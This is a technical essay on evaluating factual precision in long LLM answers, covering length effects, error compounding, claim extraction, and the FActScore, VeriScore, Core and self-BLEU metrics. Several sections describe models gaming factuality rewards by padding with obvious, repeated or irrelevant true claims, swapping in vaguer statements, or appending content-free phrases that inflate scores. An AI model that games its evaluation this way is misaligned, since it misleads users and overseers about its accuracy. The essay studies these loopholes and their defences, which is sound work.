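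Precision falls fastest near the beginning. If every hundred words contain the same number of claims, and the longer biographies repeat what the shorter ones say, the first 100 words have an error rate of 5.5%, the second 100 about 10.1% and the next 300 about 10.6%. A separate measurement fits this pattern. In biographies with about 60 claims after the first sentence, precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

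The opening sentence of a biography usually gives the person's nationality, profession and birth date, and it makes up a larger share of a short biography than of a long one. If it contains a quarter of the claims at 100 words and a twentieth at 500, these safe claims would account for roughly 1.3 points of the 4-point difference between the two lengths, so most of the difference must have another cause.

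### Running out of well-known facts

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. One is that early errors lead to later ones. Another is that a model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. The third, which they call facts exhaustion, is that a model uses its most reliable facts first and then fills the remaining space with doubtful ones.

In one test of the effect of long text, GPT-4o wrote a first section of 100 to 500 words about a person's early life or personal life, then 200 words about the person's career. Only the career section was scored. Its precision was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. When the first section covered personal life, precision rose from 92.5% to 92.8%. The amount of preceding text made almost no difference at these lengths, but it might matter more in reports of several thousand words.

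The test of facts exhaustion compared 400-word responses on one topic with 400-word responses divided equally between two topics, which needed only half as many facts about each. Precision for early life and career was 86.0% when each topic had its own response and 88.3% when they shared one. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. By the same arithmetic as before, the first 200 words on early life or career had an error rate of about 12% and the next 200 about 16%.

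This is good evidence that the loss of precision depends on how much the model must say about one thing. It is less direct evidence about what the model knows, since nobody can list the facts that GPT-4o had available. One of the published errors also doesn't look like a case of running out of facts. The verifier rejected the 200-word biography's claim that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, but the 100-word version already mentions that appointment and dates it to February 2010.

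If facts exhaustion is the main cause, a model asked for a shorter answer leaves out the facts it would have reached last, which are more often wrong. Changing the length then also changes which facts the reader gets, so it is hard to remove the effect of length from a comparison without changing anything else.

### Whether one error leads to the next

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that errors build up. They marked each claim in a biography as right or wrong and calculated the correlation between the marks of neighbouring claims. It was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-4o, the correlation was close to zero for claims further apart.

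They also planted errors in the first sentences of the biographies and let GPT-4o continue from there. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. Across all the biographies, the planted errors lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. The precision of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and the precision of all the text after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%.

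This test deserves particular weight because the researchers chose where the errors went. A model's own mistakes tend to fall in biographies of people it knows little about, where later claims would probably be wrong anyway. But the planted errors were mild. At 83% precision, most claims in the altered sentences were still true, and little in an actor's career depends on his exact birth date. Giving someone the wrong profession might cause more errors in the rest of the biography.

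Chakrabarti, by contrast, found that errors became significantly more common from the start of a response to the end in 20 of 22 combinations of model and prompt set. The study tested 11 open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, using a regression that gave each response its own baseline so that hard subjects would not distort the trend. On LongFact++, Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from about 21% at the start to 42% at the end, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 11% to 28%.

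Chakrabarti stresses that this decline gets worse as models get bigger. The relative increase was 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 153% for the largest. The pattern is much weaker in percentage points, where the increase was about 9 for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest. Much of the growth in the relative figure comes from the larger models' lower starting rates.

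A rising error rate within a response is compatible with what Zhao and colleagues found, since a model that states its best-known facts first will also make more errors towards the end. Chakrabarti objects that accuracy declines both for subjects with a Wikipedia page and for subjects without one, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole cause. But comparing well-documented subjects with obscure ones doesn't test whether a model runs out of facts it knows about any one subject.

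The main disagreement is over how strongly an error in one claim predicts an error in the next. Chakrabarti compares the chance of an error after an unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one, using only responses that contain both kinds. The ratio rises from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 1.71 in Qwen3-8B. The correlation between the correctness of neighbouring claims roughly equals the difference between those two chances, so the two studies' results can go in one table. The row for GPT-4o is calculated from a correlation of 0.1 and an error rate of 9.5%.

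| Model | Error rate after a supported claim | Error rate after an unsupported claim | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o (calculated) | 9% | 19% | 10 points | 2.2 |

Zhao and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.1 as weak, yet it corresponds to a higher ratio than any of Chakrabarti's in the table. (Chakrabarti's ratios are higher, up to 2.85, when responses with only right or only wrong claims are included, but those ratios also reflect how hard each subject is.) The two studies disagree more about how to measure the effect than about the data. The difference is also almost the same for the three larger Qwen3 models. Their ratios rise because errors after a supported claim become rarer, so the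 ratios are poor evidence that one error causes more later errors in a bigger model.

A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Suppose a model writes two equally long responses with error rates of 20% and 60%, and no claim influences its neighbours. Across both responses, the chance of an error is 50% after an unsupported claim and 33% after a supported one, a ratio of 1.5. Both responses would pass Chakrabarti's filter, because each contains right and wrong claims. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each claim against the average of its own response. Claim extraction may still explain part of their correlation, since one wrong phrase can produce two neighbouring wrong claims.

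Decoding seems to matter less than one might expect. In the main experiments, Chakrabarti's models sampled each token from their full distributions, whereas GPT-4o used greedy decoding. But when Chakrabarti repeated the analysis with greedy decoding on 32 prompts, the ratio was between 1.43 and 2.14 for five Qwen3 models. The choice of model may matter more. Llama-3.1-8B, the only small open model that Zhao and colleagues tested, had a correlation of 0.18, close to the 20 or 21 points of the larger Qwen3 models.

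A fairer test of whether long answers lower accuracy uses the same facts in short and long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) did this with 3,000 questions in groups of five. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each question by itself and then all five in one response, using greedy decoding. Almost every model was more accurate when it answered the questions separately. Facts exhaustion can't explain that gap, because the questions determined which facts the models had to give. So, at least for small models, a longer task seems to lower accuracy even when the required facts are the same.

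In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. It also fell from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row. These figures are harder to interpret than the gap between separate and combined answers. The later questions may have been more difficult. Also, half of the subjects came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so long runs of right or wrong answers would occur even if no answer affected the next.

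### When a request for brevity adds errors

The experiments so far suggest that models hallucinate less when they answer briefly. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, found the opposite for questions that treat a false story as true. They took the stories from satirical websites and misleading forum posts and asked 17 models about them. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. A model passed if it didn't present the false story as fact.

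Each of the 17 models answered 876 questions, 446 with an instruction to be brief (such as to answer "in a few words") and 430 without. Eleven did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. The other six, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference.

GPT-4o was one of the eleven. The same model, though perhaps not the same version, became more accurate per claim when Zhao and colleagues asked for shorter biographies, and less reliable when Le Jeune and colleagues asked for shorter answers to loaded questions. The difference between the tasks is the most likely reason. A model can shorten a biography by leaving out a doubtful date, but the question about elite units asks for the name of a country, and the shortest direct answer, "Italy", accepts the false story. Phare also passes or fails a whole answer instead of calculating the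 share of its claims that are correct.

Dora (2025), writing for Giskard, the company that runs Phare, offers an explanation in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*. Dora argues that a good rebuttal needs space, so a model told to be brief has to choose between inventing a short answer and seeming unhelpful. This is plausible, but lack of space can't be the whole problem, because the judges accepted a simple statement that the model knew of no such event, which takes only a few words. The instruction to be brief may also have encouraged the models to assume the question had a short factual answer.

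These results come from models of 2024 and 2025. In Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at correcting explicit false claims but had no advantage on questions with a subtle false premise. Giskard published no new comparison of brief and neutral instructions, so it isn't clear whether asking for brevity still does as much harm. Zhao and colleagues measured the length effect on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so its size in current models is also uncertain. Chakrabarti's 2026 results show that errors still increase towards the end of a response in newer open models.

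### Length as a nuisance and as part of a method

Whether an evaluator should remove the effect of length depends on why the answers differ in length. Sometimes the reason is unrelated to the question under study. For example, one company may tell its model to be thorough, while another may want answers that fit on a phone screen. If the question is which model knows more, a fair comparison has to remove the effect of this difference.

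In other cases a method lowers the hallucination rate by changing how much the model writes, as Binary RAR did. Subtracting the contribution of length would then understate the benefit to readers. It would still be sensible to compare such a method with the untrained model instructed to write about as much as the trained one does. An instruction takes almost no effort, and in Zhao and colleagues' biographies it reduced the unsupported fraction by 42%.

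Training can also change length in either direction. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) compares several ways to train models that answer from retrieved documents. Penalizing copying shortened Llama models' answers to 56–89% of the untrained models' word count. The paper's own method improved faithfulness to the documents by up to 15.6 points, and brevity can't explain that gain because its answers on unfamiliar question sets were longer than the untrained models'. If error rates rise with length in this task too, the raw comparison makes the method look slightly worse than it is.

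### Four ways to hold length steady

The simplest way to hold length fixed is a generation cap, like the one of about 256 tokens in Chakrabarti's steering experiment. A cap allows a fair comparison of error rates in the text before the cut-off, but the first 100 words of a long biography differ from a biography written to be 100 words long. The short biography has to cover the whole life, so it will probably include the safest or most important facts. A cap also favours a method that delays the model's riskier claims, because more of them then fall after the cut-off.

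Asking both models for the same length gives a more useful comparison. It shows how accurate each model is for a user who wants, say, 200 words. The evaluator chooses the length before the model writes, so the model's uncertainty about the subject can't influence it. But not all models follow the instruction. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that one brevity instruction shortened the answers of large models by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but those of small models by only 15%. Asking each model for several lengths, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o, yields a curve for each one and makes these differences in length easy to see.

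Evaluators can also match responses after generation, by comparing only pairs of about the same length. This estimates the difference between the models on subjects where their responses happen to be similarly long. The result may not apply to other subjects, and the discarded pairs are often the ones in which a method had the most effect.

The last option is regression, in which the evaluator estimates how the error rate varies with length and uses the estimate to predict what each model's rate would be if all the answers were equally long. The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate that AlpacaEval introduced in 2024. Its language-model judge tended to choose longer answers, so developers could raise their scores by making models wordier. The adjusted version fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one predictor, and calculates the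 win rate with that difference set to zero.

That correction makes sense for AlpacaEval because the preference for length is mostly a fault of the judge. For factual precision, however, subtracting the effect of length removes a real difference in accuracy. A larger share of the claims in GPT-4o's 500-word biographies were wrong, and changing the judge would not alter that. The corrected rate is an estimate for a hypothetical model that writes at a standard length, and it is only as good as the assumed relation between length and error. The reversed ranking of concise and verbose answers in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* is an estimate of this kind.

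### Why adjusting for the length a model chose can mislead

Matching and regression both use the length of the finished answer, which depends partly on the model's knowledge of the subject. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones and to vary more in length. Length alone detected errors about as well as some much more elaborate methods. Uncertainty seems to go with longer answers in Mistral, but it goes with shorter ones in a model that has learned to leave out uncertain claims. A length correction based on Mistral would therefore push such a model's results in the wrong direction.

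A made-up example shows how serious the error can be. A model writes 300-word biographies, half about famous people and half about obscure ones. In each biography, 5% of the claims are unsupported if the person is famous and 40% if the person is obscure, so the average is 22.5%. A useless method then randomly deletes two-thirds of the claims about each obscure person, shortening those biographies to 100 words. The expected average is still 22.5%, because random deletion doesn't change the expected rate in each biography.

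Now suppose an evaluator tries to control for length by comparing only biographies of 300 words. The rate is 22.5% without the method and 5% with it, because no obscure people remain in that group. A method that has no effect on the rate therefore appears to lower it by 17.5 points. If the method did lower the rate for obscure people, from 40% to 15%, the true average would fall by 12.5 points, but the matched comparison would still show a drop of 17.5.

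Keeping each subject's two biographies together prevents this mistake, since the evaluator would see that the obscure subjects have no pairs of equal length. But the method may still shorten exactly the answers the model is least certain about, so there are no 300-word versions of those answers with the method applied. A regression can only extrapolate how accurate they would have been. Asking for a fixed length before the model writes avoids the extrapolation, but it may also prevent the method from working as it normally does.

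### What equal token counts rule out

In Chakrabarti's data, the tiny differences in length between control and steered responses could account for little of the drop in error rate. If the error rate of Qwen3-8B rises evenly from 21% to 42% over a response, removing the last tenth would lower the average by about one point, whereas steering lowered it by about 22 points. Even a response that stopped after its first few claims would have an error rate of around 21%, well above the steered model's 12.8%.

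Stopping early therefore couldn't have produced such a drop. But a model can fill the same number of tokens with safer facts, so equal token counts don't rule out the kind of selection GPT-4o made when Zhao and colleagues asked for 100 words. The image-captioning method AGLA, for example, lowered recall without shortening LLaVA-NeXT's captions.

The same number of tokens can also hold different amounts of content. In Chakrabarti's control responses, Llama-3.2-1B used about 38 tokens per claim and Qwen3-4B about 30, so Qwen3-4B made over a quarter more claims in responses of nearly the same length. Part of the gap may arise because model families split words into tokens differently, so word counts are a safer basis for comparing families.

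*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports a possible case of answers becoming less specific. When the researchers enlarged the document collection from about 5,000 to 50,000, a standard system retrieved relevant documents less well, and the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Yet its faithfulness score rose from 0.739 to 0.793. One explanation the researchers consider is that noisier documents led the model to write safer, vaguer answers, which are easier to support. Confirming this would require people to rate how specific the answers were, since an answer can become vaguer without becoming shorter.

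## Whether claim count measures information

A response can lose detail without getting shorter, so the number of claims seems to be a better measure of content than the number of tokens. Chakrabarti uses the claim count as "the informativeness signal at fixed length". If the count holds steady, a lower hallucination rate can't be explained by the model simply dropping its doubtful claims.

### How far deletion can lower the rate

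Suppose that a share r of a model's claims are unsupported, and that a method deletes a share d of all the claims. Deletion lowers the rate most if every deleted claim was unsupported. In that case the new rate is

(r − d) / (1 − d)

In Chakrabarti's steering experiment, Qwen3-8B's claims per response fell 9.8%, from 8.48 to 7.65. Deletion alone could have lowered its hallucination rate from 34.6% to about 27.5%, but the steered responses had a rate of 12.8%. Llama-3.2-3B made 4.7% fewer claims, which could have lowered its rate from 45.7% to about 43.0%, but the observed rate was 11.9%. The last column of the table shows the share of claims that would have had to be deleted for deletion alone to produce the whole drop.

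| Model | Claims lost | Lowest rate from deletion | Observed rate | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8% | 50.6% | 21.6% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7% | 43.0% | 11.9% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 4.7% | 58.7% | 39.4% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9% | 34.9% | 21.9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | none (count rose) | 21.9% | 8.8% | 14% |

Net deletion therefore can't explain the drop, even in the five models whose counts fell.

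The calculation is approximate because the counts include the shared opening and the rates do not. If half of Qwen3-8B's claims were in the opening, deletion could have lowered its rate to about 18.7%. Deletion could have lowered it to 12.8% only if about 61% of the claims were in the opening, and the corresponding share for Llama-3.2-3B is 88%. Such long openings seem unlikely, since Chakrabarti's controller changed an average of 16 tokens in each Qwen3-8B response, two at a time. The first of these roughly eight interventions probably came well before the middle of the response.

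### Substitution at a steady count

A method can replace claims without changing the claim count, as in the version of the Varga biography with two replaced claims. If it replaces unsupported claims one for one with supported ones, and the replaced claims make up a share s of all claims, the hallucination rate falls from r to r − s, reaching zero when s equals r.

A few substitutions would be enough to produce Chakrabarti's results, because by the earlier estimate Qwen3-8B gained only about one supported claim per response. Whether the steered responses were as informative as before therefore depends largely on what that claim was. It could be the correct date in place of a wrong one, or a remark that the person made important contributions to the field, and the claim count would be the same in both cases.

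Vagueness could lower the rate without any new supported claims, because Chakrabarti drops undecided claims from the rate but apparently not from the count. If the count stayed the same, a quarter of Qwen3-8B's judged claims would have to change from unsupported to undecided to explain the whole drop in its rate. That seems unlikely, because only one of its 19 claims was undecided at each strength in the separate test between consecutive claims. Vagueness is a more plausible explanation for Llama-3.2-3B, which had far more undecided claims in that test.

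The same ambiguity affects methods that retrain the model. Amatya and colleagues compared the released version of FactAlign, a method that trains on responses labelled desirable or undesirable, with its base model on 190 prompts. The average number of claims barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.2, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. Deletion could explain less than a third of that fall. The counts don't show whether the extra supported claims were as precise as the unsupported ones they replaced.

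### How extraction sets the number and size of claims

A claim count also depends on how the extractor divides the text. If a response says "Ilse Varga was born in Szeged in 1931" and only the year is wrong, an extractor that keeps the sentence whole finds one unsupported claim. An extractor that separates the place from the year finds two claims, one of them supported. One that cuts as finely as SAFE did with Longwood House might add "Ilse Varga was born" and "Szeged is a place". The unsupported fraction is 100%, 50% or 25%, depending on the extractor.

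Song and colleagues tried to standardize the size of a claim by defining it as a single event or state and the details needed to identify it. VeriScore therefore counts the statement that Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in California in 1993 as one claim with three parts, and the verifier should accept it only if the evidence supports all three. The extractor also receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names.

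Three people compared the lists of claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE, and chose VeriScore's as having less uncheckable content in 334 of 360 judgments. They found that SAFE extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number" and vague ones such as "All My Sons has key themes". Trivial claims are nearly always supported, so including them lowers the measured hallucination rate.

Longer claims are harder to confirm because a search has to find evidence for every part and for the connection between the parts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that a 1968 championship win solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. An extractor could split it into the win and the reputation, which are both easy to verify, but would lose the connection between them. Claim length varied in samples of 200, where FActScore's claims from biographies averaged 7 words and claims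 GPT-4 extracted from its answers to everyday questions averaged 12, though the texts differed as well as the extractors.

Some of these effects cancel out if the extractor treats both sides of a comparison alike, but they may not if the method under test changes how the model writes. When Amatya and colleagues tried to retrain a small model with FactAlign, the average response shrank by 16%, from 705 to 593 words, while the density of claims rose from 7.7 to 10.0 per hundred words. This implies that the number of claims per response rose from about 54 to 59. The model would therefore seem less informative if judged only by length, but more informative if judged only by claim count.

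Two answers can also have the same number of claims even if one gets the fact the reader wanted wrong. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had a language model answer 6,733 questions at length and then falsify the most important fact in each answer. One altered answer makes Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache and keeps nearly everything else. For questions with a single right answer, the originals averaged 22.4 claims and the falsified versions 22.3. A language model rated an average of only 4.3 claims in the originals as vital to the question. Across the dataset, FActScore's precision fell by only about 5–7% when the key fact was wrong.

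### Repeated and obvious claims

Repetition raises both the claim count and factual precision if the model repeats something true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would have a perfect score. To test how far a model could exploit this, they wrote a few example biographies, some stating only obvious facts and others repeating easy ones. They then used a language model to generate more in the same styles, and trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2 to imitate them. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and contains little information about most people.

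Their remedy, called Core, filters the claims after extraction and before verification. It chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that no chosen claim implies another. If a biography contains both "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" and "Michael Collins was a pilot", only one of them can count. (Core also requires that most of the chosen claims follow from the sentences they came from, since extractors sometimes distort the text.)

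The weights favour claims that aren't obvious. An evaluator first lists statements that are true of almost any subject in the field, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". For a claim c, the weight is

w(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h) over all statements h on the list

where P(c | h) is a trained model's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, given only the obvious statement h. A claim that is 90% likely on that basis has a weight of about 0.1, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. Core also discards claims that follow directly from an obvious statement.

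The weights also affect how finely a sentence is divided. With equal weights, Core would select as many small claims as possible, but with these weights it keeps a compound claim whole if the compound is less likely than it would be if its parts were independent.

The table gives FActScore precision on biographies of 112 people, with and without the filter.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
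|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

By ordinary FActScore, GPT-2's platitudes have a hallucination rate of 18%, compared with 46% for Mistral's real biographies. Under Core, GPT-2 has the higher rate. GPT-2 gained little from repetition, perhaps because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat that fact.

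In another test, Jiang and colleagues changed about half of the supported claims in Mistral's ordinary biographies to false ones and then added sentences from the models trained to pad. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean originals on FActScore, but never on Core.

These texts were deliberately bad, so it is less clear how well Core would detect a slight drift towards safer statements. Core may also discard too many claims. On medical questions, it lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and without human labels it is hard to know whether the removed claims were obvious. But repetition also occurs in models that weren't trained to repeat themselves. Before training in Amatya and colleagues' FactAlign test, a third of the small model's responses repeated some sentence at least three times.

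### Phrases with no content

Some automatic metrics can reward text that contains no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied metrics that compare a summary with its source document. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric scored highest, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses".

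On four of the six metrics tested, a content-free phrase submitted in place of a summary scored over 0.2 points higher than the original summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding such a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors. In an example chosen for its large effect, a claim about the "structural memory" of water scored 0.005 on the metric MiniCheck, and 0.49 with the phrase appended.

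The metric least affected was a prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to rate the summary's consistency with the source. Chakrabarti's verifier is also a prompted language model, so stock phrases probably didn't produce the reduction there. But a verifier that ignores empty phrases may still accept obvious truths, and it would be right to, because they are supported. An evaluator who wants to discount such claims therefore needs a separate measure.

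### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Developers who train models against a factuality metric face all these loopholes at once. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason at length before answering factual questions, using VeriScore to check the answers during training. They report that rewarding precision alone encouraged much shorter answers, because it is far easier for a model to state one fact correctly than fifty without an error.

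Rewarding detail as well creates a different loophole. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and many supported claims, but almost none of them were about Wildes.

The final reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T has three parts:

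R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Adding 1 to the denominator prevents an error, but it also means that even the precision term discourages the shortest answers, as Amatya and colleagues note. The one-sentence biography of Ilse Varga scores 1/2, or 0.50, on this term, although its precision is 100%. The original, with six supported claims out of ten, scores 0.55, and the version that omits five doubtful claims scores 0.67. This penalty may be why the published test of the precision term by itself doesn't show the expected loss of detail.

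The table shows results for several rewards, averaged over six sets of prompts. The total number of claims is the sum of the published supported and unsupported counts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Unsupported fraction | Total claims | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0% | 45.6 | 23.5 | 50.0% |
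| Precision | 30.3% | 40.1 | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 25.5% | 48.8 | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 31.9% | 39.8 | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 32.9% | 45.6 | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 33.0% | 61.2 | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail is probably the best evidence that claim counts can be misleading. It has the lowest hallucination rate in the table. It makes 63% more supported claims than the original model but only 7% more claims in total, a change as small as those in Chakrabarti's experiment. Yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers in nearly two-thirds of comparisons. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues looked more closely and found that the trained model had added correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question. The model trained on all three parts with λ at 0.01 makes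 exactly as many claims as the original, and its answers won slightly more than half the time.

The main model was trained for precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. Its unsupported fraction fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and its "detail level" rose by 23%. Detail level here means the number of supported claims, so the increase doesn't show that the claims became more specific. The number of supported claims hardly changed on two of the six sets (from 36.8 to 37.2 on LongFact, for example), but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory, a set of difficult prompts. Despite that increase, the trained model won only 47.1% of the comparisons on Factory.

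A weight of only 0.1 on relevance was enough to discourage padding, which is a little surprising. Adding ten true but irrelevant statements to the original Varga biography would raise the first part of the reward by 0.22, more than the judge could take away. But the main model's answers contain about 40 claims, and at that length ten such statements would add only about 0.06, which is less than a lost comparison would subtract.

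Matching training responses for length was less successful and evidently didn't keep the answers useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs matched to within 10% in length, as in the Binary RAR study. The better response in each pair had precision at least 10 points higher. The resulting model had an unsupported fraction of 32.2% and 25.7 supported claims per answer, so it avoided the shortcut. But its win rate was 37.8%, against 54.4% for the main model, which had nearly the same hallucination rate.

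An example published with the results shows how a trained model can replace precise claims with vaguer ones. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model wrote that the hospital's emergency department receives over 170,000 visits a year, a figure the paper marks as false. The trained model gave no number and described the department as one of the busiest in the city. It also included the hospital's street address, which is specific and useful, and a sentence saying the institution "has undergone significant transformations", which would fit almost any old hospital. All of these could count as claims, but a reader would value them very differently.

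The win rates are also limited evidence, because GPT-4o may mark an answer down for its style or organisation, and no people checked its judgments. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the training but didn't get the published gains. On biographies, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. However, they ran 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small add-on instead of the whole model, so their result is weak evidence about the full method.

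They also found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, and biographies with more of these claims received a higher reward. But 36% is at the bottom of the range for the methods that answered at length, so it doesn't show that the reward caused the padding. Removing the relevance term made no measurable difference in their shorter run.

### Measuring specificity directly

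A more direct measure of information is how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. Suppose a reader knows only that Ilse Varga was born between 1801 and 2000 and considers every year equally likely. Learning that she was born in the twentieth century halves the number of possible years, which is 1 bit of information. "Born in the 1930s" leaves 10 of the 200 years and provides 4.3 bits, and "born in 1931" leaves only one year and provides 7.6 bits. Each of these statements counts as one claim.

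Core's weight is the same quantity on a different scale, calculated with probabilities from a trained model. An evaluator could report both the total and the average weight of the supported claims in each response. If a method replaces a wrong birth year with the right one, the total rises by the full weight of the date. If it replaces the wrong year with the correct century, the total still rises a little, because the reader learns something true, but the average will usually fall. The two measures together would distinguish these cases, which claim counts and hallucination rates can't do.

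The sum must include only supported claims, because a false claim can be very surprising. The false claim "Ilse Varga won an Olympic medal in fencing" would have a high weight. The exact length of the river Tisza would also have a high weight, though it tells the reader nothing about Varga. Jiang and colleagues therefore offer a version that sets the weight of irrelevant sentences to 0. They didn't test whether people would rank ordinary claims by specificity in the same order as the weights, so small differences between two averages would be hard to interpret.

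Comparing claims in pairs avoids the need for probabilities. The implication test that Dejl and colleagues use for coverage could also compare a control response with a new one. It would show that "born in 1929" was replaced by something vaguer, even if 1929 was wrong. A list of reference facts can't reveal this change, because the false date was never on the list. However, pairs can be hard to find, because a response may discuss something else entirely after steering, leaving many claims with no counterpart.

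Counting the names, dates and numbers among the supported claims would take less work. This count would have detected the missing visitor figure in the Bellevue example if the figure had been correct. But the count is the same whether a response says "hydrologist" or "scientist", and it rises with exact figures that nobody asked for.

Specificity also differs from importance, which Wanner and colleagues measure with a separate score. A language model labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, without considering whether it is true. Precision over the vital claims is then

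supported vital claims / all vital claims

and a stricter yes-or-no score flags any response with an unsupported vital claim. A precise but marginal fact doesn't help a model on either score. Neither score can reliably detect a missing answer, though, because the labels apply only to claims that the response contains. For questions with a single right answer, responses from which Wanner and colleagues had removed the key fact still contained an average of 3.6 claims labelled vital. Detecting the omission requires a list of what the response should have included.

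For an experiment as small as Chakrabarti's, people could do much of this by hand. The 23 pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B contain about 370 claims. A few readers could compare each pair, without knowing which response was steered, and mark where one gives a date or name and the other says something safer.

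## What self-BLEU can and cannot show

Chakrabarti's table reports self-BLEU alongside token and claim counts. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the responses in a set share, so a model that answers every question with the same few safe phrases would have a high score. But responses can differ in wording and still say very little, so a steady self-BLEU supports a narrower conclusion than the token and claim counts do.

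### From BLEU to self-BLEU

BLEU began as a score for machine translation. It compares a text with one or more reference texts by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n, the precision is

p_n = n-grams in the text that also occur in a reference / all n-grams in the text

The count in the numerator is "clipped". If a word occurs twice in the text but at most once in any one reference, only one of the two occurrences counts. BLEU is then the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 up to some maximum N, usually 4, multiplied by a brevity penalty:

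BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the text is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the text and r is the length of the reference. It prevents a very short text from scoring well by including only a few words that are likely to match.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned BLEU into a measure of variety by using a model's own outputs as the references. For a set S of responses,

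self-BLEU(S) = average over every response s in S of BLEU(s, all the other responses in S)

They wanted to detect mode collapse, in which a text generator keeps producing the same sentence or a small family of similar ones.

### Five pairs of sentences

The table gives the self-BLEU of several pairs of sentences, computed from only single words and two-word sequences. The sentences in each pair are equally long, so the brevity penalty is 1.

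| Pair | Single words shared | Two-word sequences shared | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada was born in Lyon in 1931" / "Ben was born in Oslo in 1942" | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.44 |
| "Ada was born in Europe in peacetime" / "Ben was born in Asia in wartime" | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.44 |
| "Ada was born in Lyon in 1931" / "Ben was born in Oslo in 1943" | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.44 |
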